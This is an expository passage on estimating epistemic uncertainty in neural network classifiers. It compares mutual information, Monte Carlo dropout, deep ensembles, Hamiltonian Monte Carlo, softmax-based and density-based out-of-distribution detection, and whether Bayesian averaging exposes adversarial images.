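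Last-layer Laplace adds little computation. On the CIFAR-10 test set, predictions took 1.2 seconds with the point estimate and 1.7 seconds with last-layer Laplace, after a one-time 23 seconds to fit the bell curve. They took 100 seconds with the diagonal version and 151 seconds with the Kronecker-factored one. All the versions describe the posterior around a single peak, so they miss parameter settings elsewhere that fit the data equally well. The last-layer version also misses any uncertainty about the features.

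### Splitting predictive entropy

An averaged prediction of 50/50 can arise because every parameter setting gives an even split, or because half the settings are confident in one class and half in the other. The individual predictions distinguish these cases.

Mutual information measures how far the individual predictions are from their average:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x, \omega) \log \frac{p(y \mid x, \omega)}{p(y \mid x, D)}\right]$$

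where 𝔼_ω means an average over the posterior. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the expression splits into two parts. The numerator gives minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the denominator's part, averaging p(y | x, ω) over the posterior gives p(y | x, D), so that part is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Therefore

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H[p(y \mid x, \omega)]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

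Expected entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once the parameters are fixed, such as uncertainty caused by an ambiguous stroke. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm also equals the factor by which seeing the label y would change the probability of ω. Mutual information is therefore how much one would expect to learn about the parameters from seeing the correct label. Smith and Gal use this interpretation to justify mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because a label adds little information about the parameters if the data already determine the ones that matter for that input.

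Three cases with two classes show how the split works. The entropies are in bits, so an even split has an entropy of 1.

| Probability of class 1 across settings | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All give 0.99, and class 1 is wrong | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

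Class confidence and predictive entropy are the same in the first two cases, but mutual information differs. None of these measures distinguishes the error in the third case from a correct prediction that every setting makes with 99% confidence, since they all depend only on what the settings predict. If every setting relied on the same misleading feature, such as red stitching for a baseball, averaging would reproduce the mistake.

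Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy can't be negative. If the averaged prediction gives one of two classes 99%, mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. Smith and Gal point out that an adversarial attack that drives the averaged prediction towards a confident wrong answer lowers its entropy, so mutual information must be low too. Mutual information therefore can't flag such an attack, though it may still flag one that fools only the point estimate, if the other parameter settings disagree.

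Some researchers use a simpler measure, the variance of the softmax probabilities across settings, averaged over the classes. Smith and Gal show why it often behaves like mutual information. Draw T settings, and let p_ij be the probability that setting i gives class j, with p̂_j as the average over settings. Using natural logarithms, the estimate of mutual information is

$$\hat{I} = \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ij} \log p_{ij} - \hat{p}_j \log \hat{p}_j\right)$$

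Near p = 1, log p is approximately p − 1. Making that substitution everywhere turns p log p into p² − p. The linear terms cancel because the average of p_ij is p̂_j, which leaves

$$\hat{I} \approx \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ij}^2 - \hat{p}_j^2\right)$$

This is the variance for each class, summed over the classes. If there are two classes, and half the settings give one of them a probability of 0.6 and half give it 0.4, both mutual information and its approximation come to 0.020. The approximation is much worse when the average prediction is confident. For settings split between 0.999 and 0.981, mutual information is 0.0050 but the summed variance is only 0.0002, because the substitution fails badly for the small probabilities of the other class. The two measures may therefore rank confident predictions differently, which matters because attackers aim for confident predictions.

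### Monte Carlo dropout

Calculating mutual information requires predictions from many settings, and Monte Carlo dropout is an easy way to produce them. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, which keeps a network from relying too much on particular combinations of them. To use it for averaging:

1. Train the network with dropout, commonly with a fixed probability of switching off each unit.
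2. Leave dropout on when classifying a new input. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each run uses a different parameter setting ω_t.
3. Run the input T times and average the softmax outputs.
4. Subtract the average entropy of the T outputs from the entropy of their average to estimate mutual information.

Averaging takes T runs instead of one, with no extra training if the network already uses dropout. A small T adds some noise to the average. If half the parameter settings give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the average of 20 runs typically differs from the true value of 0.5 by about 0.11.

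The random masks approximate the posterior through variational inference. A developer chooses a simple family of distributions, here the masked versions of a set of weights, and trains to find the member closest to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, explain why this tends to underestimate uncertainty. The divergence penalises the approximation for including settings that have almost no probability under the posterior, but not for leaving out settings that are probable. The approximation can therefore cover one peak of the posterior and miss the others. They propose a different training loss that reduces this problem but requires several random runs per example during training.

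The shape of the approximating family causes another problem. *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, 2019) reports that neither dropout nor a Gaussian that treats every weight as independent can fit the data confidently and also be more uncertain between well-separated clusters of data. Inputs between clusters are unfamiliar, so this is a serious flaw in a method meant to detect such inputs.

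Dropout's uncertainty estimate also doesn't change when the corner pixel is inked. Training pulls that pixel's weight to zero, and a random mask multiplies the weight by zero or one, so it stays at zero in every run. The runs still differ because dropout removes other pixels, but they differ by the same amount whether the corner is blank or inked.

### Whether dropout's spread shrinks with more data

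Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) object in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of dropout's predictions need not. They prove that, with a fixed dropout rate, copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the trained dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss per example, which copying doesn't change. The best weights and the distribution of random masks therefore stay the same, and so does the spread of the predictions.

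A posterior would narrow with more data. After 50 heads in 100 coin tosses, the posterior for the coin's bias has a standard deviation of about 0.05. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, it is about 0.005. Dropout with a fixed rate would give both datasets the same spread. Osband and colleagues admit that their lemma is "somewhat contrived", and real data seldom arrive as exact copies. The problem remains, though, because the developer chooses the dropout rate and the data don't influence it.

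The usual reply is to let training choose the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that a fixed rate is a defect, since a network could then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. They add the dropout rate p_l of each layer to the quantities that training adjusts, and minimise

$$\text{average loss} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_l \left[\frac{\ell^2 (1 - p_l)}{2}\lVert M_l \rVert^2 - K_l\, H(p_l)\right]$$

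where N is the number of training examples, M_l holds the layer's weights before masking, K_l is the number of units feeding into the layer, and ℓ sets the strength of the prior. H(p_l) is the entropy of the choice between keeping and dropping a unit. It is highest at a rate of 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5. With more data, the division by N weakens that pull, and the average loss, which usually favours less random masking, drives the rate down. Copying the dataset increases N, so the lemma no longer applies.

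Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The tuned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell as well. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves for linear regression that the tuned rate approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit. The approximation then shrinks to a single setting of the parameters, as a posterior should.

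This answers the objection in principle, but only for networks whose developers tune the dropout rate, and Smith and Gal note that developers often keep it constant. Osband and colleagues add that tuning does not guarantee how fast the spread shrinks or how close it is to the exact posterior. After 10,000 points on a straight line, rates of 0.2 to 0.4 are still far from zero. Tuning can also pick a bad rate. In one experiment in *Deep Insights*, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the training objective even though the network predicted test data better without dropout. The conflict disappeared when Gal repeated the experiment with a thousand times as much data.

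### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble uses several complete networks as its sample of parameter settings. Developers train each network from a different random start, run every network on the new input, and average the softmax outputs with equal weight. Ten networks need about ten times as much storage as one, and about ten times as much computation to train and run. The networks can end up at different peaks of the posterior, whereas a Laplace approximation covers only the area around one peak. The two MNIST networks that disagreed on 54% of fooling images were a two-member ensemble of this kind.

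The networks in an ensemble may not disagree where there is no training data. Osband and colleagues describe this as the lack of a mechanism for a prior. In their example, a system that learns by trial and error has never received a reward, and every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, even in situations the system has never encountered. The same problem occurs with the corner pixel. Its weight ends at zero in every network, so they all return 98.2% for the image with the inked corner, and the mutual information is zero.

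To remedy this, they add a fixed random function to each network before training. Training adjusts only the network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. The sums agree at the training examples, but the random functions help make them differ elsewhere. In the corner-pixel example, each sum would have its own random corner weight, which no training image could change, so predictions for an inked corner would vary from one sum to another. Osband and colleagues show that, in linear regression with bell-curve noise, this procedure produces exact samples from the posterior if the developer also adds random noise to each network's copy of the labels. They offer the result as a sanity check, since it doesn't extend to deep networks.

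### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior itself instead of approximating it with a bell curve or random masks. It treats a parameter setting as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior. In each round, HMC gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. As the run gets longer, the share of recorded positions in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. The averaged prediction is the mean of the softmax outputs at these positions.

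HMC must compute the slope of the loss over the whole training set at every small step, and it takes many steps to record one setting of the parameters. Gal and Smith write that researchers consider HMC the "gold-standard" in inference, but that it doesn't scale well to large amounts of data. A run of practical length can also stay near one peak and miss others, so even HMC gives approximate results on a large network.

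An exact average would still depend on the prior. With a prior variance of 16 on the corner weight, the averaged prediction for the inked image is 81.5%. It would be 96.7% with a variance of 1 and 65.3% with a variance of 100. The training data provide no basis for choosing among these figures, because the corner is blank in every training image. *Deep Insights* likewise reports that, in experiments with dropout and similar methods, uncertainty depended heavily on the prior and the type of unit in the network, and seemed to depend less on which approximation Gal used.

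## The case that softmax confidence already reflects unfamiliar inputs

Averaging over parameters takes extra computation and its results depend on the prior, so it is worth doing only if plain softmax confidence performs clearly worse. Pearce and colleagues argue that the difference is smaller than most researchers assume. They look at out-of-distribution detection, which uses a score to separate inputs like the training data from inputs of another kind. They reason that a score with no information about epistemic uncertainty would do no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50%. Published AUROCs for softmax confidence range from about 75% to 99%, and methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

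An AUROC above 50% is limited evidence that softmax confidence reflects unfamiliar inputs, because it shows only that the score differs between two sets of images. Average brightness would also separate many pairs of datasets, even though brightness contains no information about the model. Pearce and colleagues therefore also need to explain why softmax confidence would fall on unfamiliar inputs in general, and most of their paper is about finding an explanation.

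### Useful rankings from misleading numbers

The standard comparison comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers and used class confidence alone to detect unfamiliar inputs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
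| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST | Letters in computer typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | Random noise | 91% | 90% |

Most real digits received higher confidence than the 91% average for noise images, so a random digit outranked a random noise image 90% of the time. An average of 91% on noise is absurd as a probability of being right, and Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that the probability is misleading in isolation but useful for ranking. An engineer can use the ranking by choosing a threshold from familiar data, such as the confidence that 95% of real digits exceed.

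The ranking gets worse as unfamiliar inputs come closer to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a network trained on newspaper articles to label parts of speech. The AUROC for telling unfamiliar text from newspaper text by softmax confidence was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

Later work improved the ranking without a distribution over parameters. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that widens the gap between the softmax scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images also accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3% when ODIN was used. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) points out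 that developers need examples of unfamiliar inputs to tune ODIN.

### Why confidence tends to fall

Pearce and colleagues identify two tendencies of trained networks that together lower confidence on unfamiliar images. Both concern the last layer, which compares the input's features, φ(x), with one weight vector for each class. Leaving out the bias terms, the logit of class i is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \phi(x) = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

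where θ_i is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class i. Confidence therefore depends on how long the feature vector is and how well its direction matches one class rather than the others.

The first tendency is that training spreads the classes' weight vectors evenly. Pearce and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights is lowest when all the weight vectors have the same length and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K−1), where K is the number of classes. The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. The features of each class then form a tight cluster in the direction of its weight vector. Trained networks came reasonably close to this arrangement, although the vectors for related classes, such as breeds of dog, were somewhat closer together.

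Evenly spaced clusters leave a large region between them where confidence is low. Suppose three weight vectors of length 1 are 120° apart, and a typical digit has a feature vector of length 6 that points along one of them. Its logits are 6, −3 and −3, so its confidence is 99.98%. If an unfamiliar image has a feature vector in the same direction but of length 2, confidence falls to 90.9%. If the length stays at 6 but the direction is halfway between two classes, it falls to 50.0%.

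If the classes' weight vectors are not evenly spaced, a feature vector that matches its class less well can receive higher confidence. Pearce and colleagues give an example with weight vectors pointing up, left and right. A feature vector of length 1 pointing right receives 66.5% confidence. Turning it about 26° downwards makes it match the "right" class less well but also moves it away from "up", and confidence rises to 70.0%.

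To test whether spacing matters in practice, the researchers trained a small network on three MNIST classes with the last layer's weight vectors frozen in various arrangements. They used Fashion-MNIST photographs of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy on digits was about 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC for detecting the clothing was high only when the vectors were evenly spaced or free to train. This is good evidence that spacing affects detection, because the researchers varied the spacing directly, though they used one small network and three runs per arrangement.

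Second, deep layers tend to filter for the features that distinguish the training classes. A convolutional filter, which scans an image for a local pattern, responds most strongly when the pattern matches its weights. An unfamiliar image rarely contains the right patterns in the right combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter or to point in an unusual direction. A shorter vector has the same effect on softmax as a higher temperature.

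Pearce and colleagues tested the filtering idea with digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels. They gave a network 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns that made it most confident were noisy but resembled digits. In a separate experiment, adding layers to networks kept improving their detection of unfamiliar images after it had stopped improving their accuracy.

Softmax looks so bad in sketches with one or two input dimensions partly because a network has little to filter there, and because the easiest way to leave the training data is to scale up an example, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Real images give a network more to filter, and there are easier ways to leave the training data than scaling them up.

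But random sampling covers a tiny fraction of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns and would rarely find the meaningless images that Nguyen and colleagues found by directed search. Pearce and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial inputs and calibration from their claim. They study unfamiliar images that nobody selected to fool the network.

### Overlap in the features

Softmax confidence still fails on some of these ordinary images, and Pearce and colleagues tried to measure why. One possible cause is extrapolation, where an unfamiliar image's features lie beyond a class's cluster, far from any decision boundary, so the image receives high confidence. Another is feature overlap, where the network gives unfamiliar and familiar images nearly the same features. In one example, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, gave handwritten digits similar features to boots and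 confidently labelled them as boots.

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. To separate the causes of softmax confidence missing unfamiliar inputs, they used a second score, the density of the training data at the input's features. Density is low anywhere outside the training clusters, so it can detect extrapolation that softmax misses. Neither score can separate familiar from unfamiliar images when their features coincide.

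| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Remaining gap to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 1.5 points |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 17.5 points |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 7.4 points |

Using density improved the average by 4.2 points. Pearce and colleagues attribute those points to extrapolation and to ambiguous training images that make low confidence normal. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap and conclude that overlap is the larger problem.

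The results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST differed from the average, however. Density recovered most of the loss there, so extrapolation or ambiguity was the larger problem. The attribution also assumes that the density estimate is accurate, because any unfamiliar image it misses is counted as overlap. Pearce and colleagues tuned the estimate at length, but it was still a fairly simple mixture of bell curves.

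Feature overlap also limits Bayesian methods that treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. If two images have identical features, every setting of those weights gives them identical predictions. An ensemble is more likely to distinguish them, because each of its networks learns its own features.

Better features may remove much of the problem without any averaging. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet for five tasks, including recognising pets, flowers and diseased bean leaves. Softmax entropy detected unfamiliar inputs with an average AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 100.0% for density. The test was easy, though, because the unfamiliar inputs for each task were images from the other four. In practice, a bean-leaf classifier would more likely be given a leaf with an unknown disease than a photograph of a cat.

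### Scores based on density and distance

If density does better than softmax, developers could use it directly, again with a single setting of the parameters. Mukhoti and colleagues do this in deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU):

1. Train a classifier with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances.
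2. Run the training set through the network once, and calculate the mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k of the features for each class k.
3. For a new input, calculate the density of its features under a mixture with one bell curve per class:

$$q(\phi(x)) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(\phi(x);\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here π_k is the share of training examples in class k. Low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and Mukhoti and colleagues advise against trusting the prediction at all in that case. When density is high, softmax entropy indicates how ambiguous the input is.

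The first step aims to prevent feature overlap by making the network roughly preserve distances between inputs:

$$K_L \, d(x_1, x_2) \le d(\phi(x_1), \phi(x_2)) \le K_U \, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs from having the same features, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing very large changes in the features. Feature density also responds to more data as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on larger shares of a dataset, density rose, indicating lower epistemic uncertainty, while softmax entropy stayed about the same.

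An earlier method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces softmax with distances. *probly* (2026) explains that the network computes a kernel distance from an input's features to the centre of each class, and that training includes a penalty to keep these distances meaningful. Mukhoti and colleagues object that an ambiguous digit between two centres is far from both, so DUQ can fail to distinguish it from an unfamiliar image.

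Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compare an input with individual training examples at every layer. For each layer λ, their method finds the k training examples whose outputs at that layer are closest to the input's, and collects their labels in a list Ω_λ. It then counts how many of these labels disagree with a candidate label j:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left| \{ i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \} \right|$$

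The method compares this count with the counts for a calibration set of labelled examples held back from training. The share of calibration examples with at least as many disagreements is the support for label j. The method predicts the label with the most support, and that support is the prediction's "credibility". Suppose a network has four layers and k is 75, giving 300 neighbours. If 60 of them disagree with the label "7", and 90 of 750 calibration examples have 60 or more disagreements, the support for "7" is 12%.

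Papernot and McDaniel's digit classifier gave typeface letters an average credibility of 6% and an average softmax confidence of 33%. For a network trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages were 15% and 52%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, so the lower credibility averages don't show that credibility is better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. By construction, up to about 15% of familiar images have a credibility of 15% or less for their correct label, whereas a softmax confidence of 15% would be very rare on familiar digits.

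Papernot and McDaniel's convolutional network averaged 33% confidence on typeface letters, while Hendrycks and Gimpel's fully connected digit classifier averaged 92% on letters from the same collection. Average softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs evidently depends heavily on the network, even when both networks classify about 98% or more of real digits correctly.

### Ambiguous training data

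Softmax entropy can be high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, but the usual benchmarks seldom reveal this problem because few of their images are ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which adds artificial digits with several plausible labels to ordinary MNIST. Pearce and colleagues quote their finding that softmax entropy separated Dirty-MNIST from images of clothing with an AUROC of 84.0%, compared with 97.7% for an ensemble and 99.8% for DDU. With ordinary MNIST, Pearce and colleagues obtained about 94% from softmax.

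The confusion does more harm when a system uses uncertainty to choose which examples people should label. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five most uncertain examples from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy peaked at 50%. Even with only clear digits in the pool, softmax entropy needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 160 for DDU and 155 for an ensemble using mutual information.

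They also prove that the average softmax entropy of an ensemble's members equals the ensemble's predictive entropy minus its mutual information. If two inputs have the same predictive entropy but the members disagree more about one of them, the average softmax entropy is lower for that input, so at least one member must be more certain about it. Suppose half the members give an unfamiliar image a 99% probability of being class 1 and the other half give it 1%, while all of them give an ambiguous digit 50%. Each of these networks, used alone, would wrongly be more certain about the unfamiliar image than about the digit.

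Pearce and colleagues accept that softmax confuses the two kinds of uncertainty and that individual networks vary more on unfamiliar inputs, but they expect average softmax entropy to rise on such inputs too. This is compatible with the proof, which compares inputs with similar predictive entropy. On an ordinary benchmark, most familiar images have very low predictive entropy, so disagreement and average softmax entropy can both be higher on unfamiliar ones. Pearce and colleagues add that developers can check whether their data are ambiguous, since high accuracy on training and test data implies little ambiguity.

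That check is useful for a whole dataset but less so for a single input, because a medical classifier could be 97% accurate and still be given a few truly ambiguous scans.

### The current margin

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on image pairs with little ambiguity. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over 25 runs and use ensembles of five networks. The ImageNet results use a ResNet-50 classifier and an ensemble of three.

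| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 50.7% | 59.4% | 51.2% | 55.5% |

The first three rows agree with Pearce and colleagues' estimate of 1 to 5 points. Differences of this size can still matter. On SVHN, the softmax score ranks 5.6% of pairs wrongly, compared with 2.3% for an ensemble's predictive entropy.

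On ImageNet-O, softmax entropy is no better than guessing, which is the result Pearce and colleagues said a score without epistemic information would give. However, the test is deliberately hard for softmax, because ImageNet-O was built from photographs of unfamiliar classes that an ImageNet classifier had labelled with high confidence. The ensemble's predictive entropy did hardly better. DDU uses a density score that depends on the quality of the network's features. DDU did best with ResNet-50, but with VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, its AUROC was only 51.7%, compared with 56.6% for an ensemble's mutual information.

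Recent comparisons still find that ensembles or feature distances outperform plain softmax. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) reports that measuring how much ten networks' predictions vary gives a "substantial" improvement over confidence scores on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that, with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, deep ensembles separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN best, while Monte Carlo dropout gave smaller gains over a single network.

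*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) favours Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features are from a class's mean relative to that class's spread. It also finds that center loss, a training penalty that pulls each class's features together, makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. This seems to conflict with Pearce and colleagues' analysis, in which tighter clusters leave more room for unfamiliar inputs to receive low confidence. Their diagnosis suggests that a network that compresses its features too far may pull unfamiliar images into the same clusters, which could explain the conflict.

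The better methods are still not reliable in absolute terms. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports accuracy of about 58% for both Monte Carlo dropout and the deep ensemble, with calibration errors of 0.251 and 0.206 respectively. Even the ensemble's confidence therefore differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average.

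## Whether adversarial inputs fall where the parameters disagree

Averaging predictions over plausible parameter settings can't correct an error that all the settings share, so it helps against adversarial inputs only where the settings disagree.

Smith and Gal start from the hypothesis that adversarial inputs lie off the manifold of natural images. A manifold is a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and almost every way of filling them in looks like static. Images that look like digits vary in few ways, such as slant and thickness, so they may form such a surface in the 784-dimensional space. The training data lie on this surface and constrain the network's outputs there. An adversarial change would move the image off the surface, into a region where the model makes "unconstrained extrapolations".

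The hypothesis is useful only if adversarial images lie off the manifold and different parameter settings give different predictions there, and each claim needs its own evidence. Smith and Gal want to use mutual information as a proxy for distance from the manifold because the distance itself is hard to measure. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two images look, and models of image density are difficult to scale to large images.

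### Blends of digits

Smith and Gal tested whether disagreement rises off the manifold by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first averages the pixel values of the two images. Blending a 1 and a 7 this way gives two faint digits on top of each other, unlike anything a person would write. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, called its latent code, and reconstructs the image from them. Averaging two latent codes and decoding the result gives a single shape between the two digits. If the autoencoder captures the manifold reasonably well, as Smith and Gal assume, these blends stay close to it.

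They measured the uncertainty of a dropout network along both kinds of blend. Predictive entropy rose on both wherever the class became ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent-space blend but peaked clearly along the pixel-space blend. The same pattern appeared at the midpoints of 3,000 random pairs of test digits from different classes.

This is good evidence that mutual information can distinguish an ambiguous digit from an unnatural image when predictive entropy cannot. It is only weak evidence that adversarial images are unnatural in the same way. Nobody chose the blends to fool the network, and a halfway blend is far from both digits, whereas an adversarial change can be too small to see.

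### Gaps in dropout's uncertainty

To look at uncertainty over a wider range of images, Smith and Gal trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space. They decoded points from across this space, ran the images through the dropout network and plotted its uncertainty. Mutual information was low near the training digits and generally higher farther away. It was low even between clusters of different classes, where predictive entropy was high.

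But the map also had "holes", regions far from any training digit where the network was confident about meaningless images. It confidently classified one decoded image that resembled no digit as a 2. Gal and Smith drew a similar map using HMC, a sampling method that takes a lot of computation, and found non-zero mutual information at points where dropout gave zero. The holes are therefore at least partly due to dropout, which tends to describe the posterior around only one peak.

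An attacker can exploit these gaps without calculating gradients. Gal and Smith searched the map for points far from the training data where the dropout network was confident, then decoded those points into images. They report that 76% of these images received more than 90% confidence, compared with 60% of images from a gradient-based search, but they generated only 15 images.

Smith and Gal's remedy is to train several dropout networks from different random starts and treat all their predictions as samples from the posterior. Even a small ensemble removed some of the gaps. This relies on the posterior having many peaks of roughly equal weight, and on training reaching each of them about equally often, which Smith and Gal say nobody can guarantee. In a test on MNIST by Gal and Smith, an attack that could alter each pixel by up to 0.1 changed the label of 37% of images with one dropout network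 and 26% with an ensemble of four. At 0.175, it changed 91% with one network and still changed 79% with the ensemble.

### A theorem about idealised networks

If dropout's approximation is to blame, a perfect Bayesian network might have no adversarial inputs at all. Gal and Smith prove this for networks that meet two conditions. They consider two classes, with p(x) as the averaged probability of class 1, and call a prediction confident if p(x) is above 1 − ε or below ε. With ε = 0.1, that means above 90% or below 10%. Their definition of an adversarial input covers two cases:

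- an input far from the training data that receives a confident prediction, such as a fooling image;
- a slightly altered version of a confidently classified input that receives a confident prediction of the other class.

The first condition, which concerns the network's design, is that an idealised network gives every training input a probability of exactly 1 or 0, matching its label, and does the same for every transformed version of that input if the transformation leaves the label's probability unchanged. Shifting a photograph slightly to one side might be one such transformation. This condition rules out the trivial solution of a network that can't be fooled because it rejects everything except its training examples. It also requires that no training input has both labels.

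The proof then uses the continuity of p(x). Since p(x) is 1 at a training input labelled 1, it stays above 0.9 within some ball around that input. Likewise, it stays below 0.1 within some ball around each input labelled 0. The theorem doesn't give the size of these balls.

The second condition applies everywhere outside the balls. It requires mutual information there to be greater than H(ε), the entropy of a prediction that gives one class a probability of ε. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.47 bits. Because mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy,

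$$H(p(x)) \;\ge\; I(x) \;>\; H(\varepsilon) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon < p(x) < 1 - \varepsilon$$

An input inside a ball therefore gets the same class as the training example at its centre, and an input outside all the balls gets no confident prediction, so neither can be adversarial.

The second condition already contains most of the conclusion. If the settings disagree enough at every input outside the balls, a one-line proof shows that the averaged prediction isn't confident there. It is harder to show that any real network meets this condition, and Gal and Smith say they have not proved that one exists. They note that some designs fail it. Very wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, and a Gaussian process may become uncertain too slowly away from the data or not at all.

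The condition is also extremely strict at the edge of a ball. If p(x) there is 0.9, predictive entropy is 0.47 bits, and mutual information can reach that value only if expected entropy is zero. Each parameter setting would have to assign probability 1 to a single class, with 90% of settings assigning it to one class and 10% to the other. Real networks change their outputs gradually as the input changes, so some settings would give intermediate probabilities at that point. Lowering the condition's threshold for mutual information would avoid this problem but allow somewhat more confident errors.

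The condition on transformations is hard to check for another reason. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) object that checking it would require knowing all the symmetries of the data. Gal and Smith accept that these symmetries are very difficult to define for real images, and suggest checking instead that the network is accurate and has low uncertainty on test images.

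### Images with a known density

Since the theorem leaves open whether real networks come close to the ideal, Gal and Smith looked for evidence in a dataset whose density they could calculate. They called it Manifold MNIST and built it from an autoencoder with a two-number latent code:

1. They took the latent codes of the real 0s, 1s and 4s and placed a small bell curve on each one.
2. They added up the bell curves for each class to get a density over the two-dimensional map.
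3. They drew 5,000 points from this density and decoded them into training images.

The first result supports the claim that adversarial images lie off the manifold. Gal and Smith attacked an ordinary network and tracked each image's density as the attack altered it. Density fell on average as the images became adversarial, and images that still resembled the originals already had low density.

They also decoded a regular grid of points from the map and used HMC to estimate each image's mutual information, which measures disagreement between parameter settings. Mutual information had a strong negative correlation with density. This supports the hypothesis, but the test compares only common and rare images that the decoder can produce, and an attack that changes individual pixels can create images that it can't.

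In the third experiment, Gal and Smith attacked the HMC network directly using the momentum iterative method, which takes repeated steps that raise the loss and carries over part of each step's direction to the next. They drew a new parameter setting at every step to approximate an attack on the whole posterior. As a control, they added plain noise of the same size.

| Maximum change | Network | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy after attack |
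|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
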